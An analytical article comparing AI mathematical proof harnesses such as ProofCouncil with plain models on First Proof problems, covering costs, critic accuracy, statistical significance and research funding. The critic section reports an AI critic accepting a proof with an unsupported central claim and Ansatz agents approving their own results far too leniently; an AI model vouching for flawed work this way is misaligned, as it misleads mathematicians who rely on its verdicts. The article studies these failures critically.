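ProofCouncil and the Moonshot harness each produced about 20 million tokens of output, but the Moonshot harness cost 50% more. The Moonshot and ChatGPT bills are both consistent with prices of $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens. At those prices, ProofCouncil's output alone would have cost about $3,400, more than its whole bill, so some of its output must have come from cheaper models, such as the GPT-5.5 model in its computing agent.

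### Most of ProofCouncil's money went on failures

This table gives the cost of each answer in dollars, with solved problems in bold.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **49** | **189** | **13** |
| 2 | **86** | **562** | **12** |
| 3 | **712** | 637 | 16 |
| 4 | 951 | 208 | 10 |
| 5 | **313** | 642 | 11 |
| 6 | No record | **218** | **11** |
| 7 | **44** | **480** | **13** |
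| 8 | 321 | 757 | 14 |
| 9 | **36** | **516** | **8** |
| 10 | 673 | 589 | 8 |

ProofCouncil's spending ranged from $36 on Problem 9 to $951 on Problem 4, which it failed. It stops when its critics accept a proof, so it spent little on easy problems. It spent $215, or 7% of its bill, on the four problems that ChatGPT also solved, $1,025 on the two that only ProofCouncil solved, and $1,945 on the three that it failed.

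The Moonshot harness also passed all four easy problems, but it spent $1,747 on them, eight times as much as ProofCouncil.

The cost of an expensive answer didn't indicate whether it was right. ProofCouncil spent $313 on its flawless answer to Problem 5 and $321 on its rejected answer to Problem 8.

Asking ChatGPT first and running ProofCouncil only on the problems that ChatGPT failed would have saved only about $215 on ProofCouncil, even with a perfect way of spotting those failures. ChatGPT's nine answers cost $106, so ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost about $1,540 each.

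### Did the critic know a good proof?

Schmitt and colleagues report that the critic helped keep wrong solutions from being accepted on almost all the problems. They describe two notable mistakes, one in which the critic accepted a wrong solution and one in which it rejected a correct one.

The critic rejected every version of the answer to Problem 3, but the referees passed it. The disagreement may have come more from different standards than from a mathematical error, because ProofCouncil's instructions require a full solution and the referees knew that even the human answer was partial. With a more lenient critic, the harness might have stopped sooner and spent less than $712.

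The mistake on Problem 8 is more worrying. A critic accepted the proof despite its unsupported central claim. The team later investigated by showing the answer to GPT-5.5 Pro in three stages:

1. With only the answer, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions, which would have been a pass.
2. With the human solution as well, it changed its recommendation to major revisions.
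3. With the referee reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved.

The model could recognise the gap, but it judged the gap correctly only when it had information that no critic has during a real attempt. Asking another copy of the same model would probably not have helped.

Fresh critics did help on Problem 10, where they rejected all seven versions that the continuing critic had accepted. Without them, ProofCouncil would presumably have stopped at the first of those versions. The extra checking didn't earn it a point, though, because the referees found the final version incomplete too.

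The UCLA group behind Ansatz later found more evidence that separate agents should review proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a version of Ansatz in which the agents that wrote proofs also reviewed them. These agents rejected only three of 831 intermediate results. A fresh verifier rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, so the self-review was clearly too lenient. The group didn't choose those 206 at random, so the error rate across all accepted results could be higher or lower than 10%.

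### What the council and the computing agent added

The council contributed most visibly to Problems 3 and 5, the two that ProofCouncil solved and ChatGPT didn't. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the GPT-5.5 Pro member gave useful ideas on both, and on Problem 10. Claude Opus suggested a correct direction on Problem 3 and made useful comments on Problem 5. Gemini was cheaper, and its contributions were less decisive. It helped confirm the approach on Problem 5 and pointed to relevant analogies on Problem 3.

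The strongest member of the council was therefore another copy of the model writing the proofs. Scientific American emphasised that the council mixed models from different companies, but some of the benefit may have come from asking the same model a specific question in a new conversation.

The computing agent worked mainly on Problems 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10. It searched the literature and tested claims from the drafts, and several times found counterexamples or other failures. Schmitt and colleagues think it was most useful when the author had a concrete claim to check, and less useful when the author needed a new strategy. Its literature searches didn't prevent the missed connection on Problem 3 or the bad citations on Problem 8.

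All this comes from the team's reading of its own logs. Nobody ran ProofCouncil on the ten problems without the council or without the computing agent, so we don't know whether it would still have solved Problems 3 and 5.

The UCLA group tested Ansatz with parts removed. Four reduced versions solved between six and eight of the June problems, while the full system solved ten. The version that couldn't ask a model for strategic advice solved six. But the reduced versions also had five workers instead of ten and different stopping rules, so the missing parts don't necessarily explain the lower scores.

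### How much can one run on ten problems show?

The scores are very little evidence that ProofCouncil does better than ChatGPT. The two systems got different results on only two of the nine problems, and ProofCouncil did better on both. A two-sided sign test, the coin-toss calculation used earlier for Momus, gives *p* = 0.5, because two tosses land the same way half the time.

ProofCouncil would have needed to win on at least six problems and lose on none to get below the usual 5% cut-off. Six wins and no losses give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If the two systems kept differing on two problems in every nine, they would need about 27 problems to differ on six.

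The referees' recommendations are better evidence. ProofCouncil got the better recommendation on six of the nine problems and the same one on the other three, so the same test gives a p-value of about 0.03. I would still be careful with this number, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known, and on Problems 4 and 8 both answers failed anyway. The recommendations suggest that the harness improved the proofs, but they are weaker evidence of how many more problems a mathematician could expect it to solve.

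The result of a single attempt also depends partly on luck. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports eight independent attempts by one agent to prove the same result. Seven succeeded and one ended with an incomplete argument. A system with that success rate on each of six problems would solve all six in about 45% of runs.

A fairer comparison would also give both systems the same budget. ProofCouncil's $3,186 would have bought about 30 separate ChatGPT answers to each of the nine problems. If ChatGPT had a 10% chance of solving Problem 5 on each attempt, it would have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 30 independent attempts.

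Somebody would then have to find the correct proof among the wrong ones, which is much of what a critic is for. The Moonshot harness also shows that spending more on the same model doesn't guarantee more solutions. But nobody gave ChatGPT 30 attempts, so we can't say how much of ProofCouncil's advantage came from its design rather than from trying for longer.

### The trial on researchers' own problems

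ProofCouncil's trial runs before the June test included 30 open problems from researchers. Schmitt and colleagues sort the 21 reviews they received like this:

| Reviewers' judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not fully checked | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem by misreading the question | 2 |

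Of the other nine problems, three had no answer and six had answers that were still awaiting review. The reviewers judged 24% of the reviewed answers complete, which covers 17% of all 30 problems. No reviewer reported a false proof of the problem as stated.

This is a decent record on problems that the researchers hadn't solved. One researcher got a complete solution that took a surprising route and went well beyond what they had expected from the project. But the team was still adjusting ProofCouncil during these runs, so they aren't an independent test of the finished system. The team also didn't report results for GPT-5.5 Pro alone on the same problems, so the trial shows that ProofCouncil could be useful to mathematicians, but not that they needed the harness.

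The team also tried three public Erdős problems and made real progress on one, number 539. It concerns the results you get when you divide each number in a set of *n* positive whole numbers by its greatest common divisor with every number in the set, including itself. For example, the set {4, 6} gives 1, 2 and 3. The problem is to find how few different results a set of *n* numbers can produce.

Published work had shown that the minimum grows at least as fast as *n*^(1/2) and no faster than *n*^(2/3). ProofCouncil found a construction that lowers the upper exponent to 1/2, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of *n*. Human experts verified the proof, and the team checked its main parts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had announced years earlier that 2/3 was not the right exponent, but the team knows of no written account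 of their work.

### What October's test adds

In the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, according to First Proof. That is about $210 per solved problem for ProofCouncil and $5 for GPT-6 Astra.

The harness, ProofCouncil, again scored higher than the plain model, GPT-6 Astra. It passed three problems that GPT-6 Astra failed, known for short as "flow entropy", "Tyurin mirrors" and "Darcy minimax". But this time the plain model also passed a problem that the harness failed, "geodesic boundaries". A sign test on three wins and one loss gives *p* = 0.63.

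If we add the nine problems from June, ProofCouncil has five wins and one loss, and *p* falls to 0.22. Combining the batches this way doesn't require the problems to be equally hard, because it compares the systems within each problem. But it wrongly treats ProofCouncil against the plain model as the same contest in both batches.

In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was also ProofCouncil's main model. In October, First Proof listed the plain entry as GPT-6 Astra, while ProofCouncil could also use GPT-6 Astra Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and two other models. Some of ProofCouncil's lead could therefore have come from these extra models. *From Solvers to Research* similarly notes that the October totals "do not isolate the causal effect of a harness".

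The changes since June are even harder to interpret. The problems and scoring were new, the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of eight, and the ProofCouncil team had had four months to improve its software. We can't tell how much each of these contributed to the rise from six to nine.

October's results do show, like the Moonshot harness's, that a harness can fail to help. MerLean, another academic harness, used GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It solved four problems, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one call per problem.

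The UCLA group ran Ansatz on the October problems with GPT-6 Astra writing and checking the proofs, and it completed nine, the same nine as ProofCouncil. That suggests ProofCouncil didn't need the Pro model to beat plain GPT-6 Astra. But the verdicts again came from Ansatz's own AI verifier, so this is weaker evidence than the referees' scores.

### Who can afford the extra solutions?

Abouzaid told Scientific American that some systems had run up almost $1,000 in charges to get a wrong answer. ProofCouncil's $951 attempt at Problem 4 fits that description. He worries about a future in which grant proposals include large budgets for buying tokens from technology companies, and called it "an economic question" about research funding and productivity. In October, First Proof raised the related concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

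ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 cost $313, which is little compared with the four to five weeks that the problem's three contributors had needed. But a mathematician also has to pay for the failed attempts and spend time finding out which ones failed. On Problem 8, the referees' time was probably worth more than the $321 that ProofCouncil's answer cost.

The concern is most serious for the few problems that a cheap model can't solve. In October, ProofCouncil solved a net two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of about $926 per additional problem. A department without that money could still have run GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems for less than the price of a textbook.
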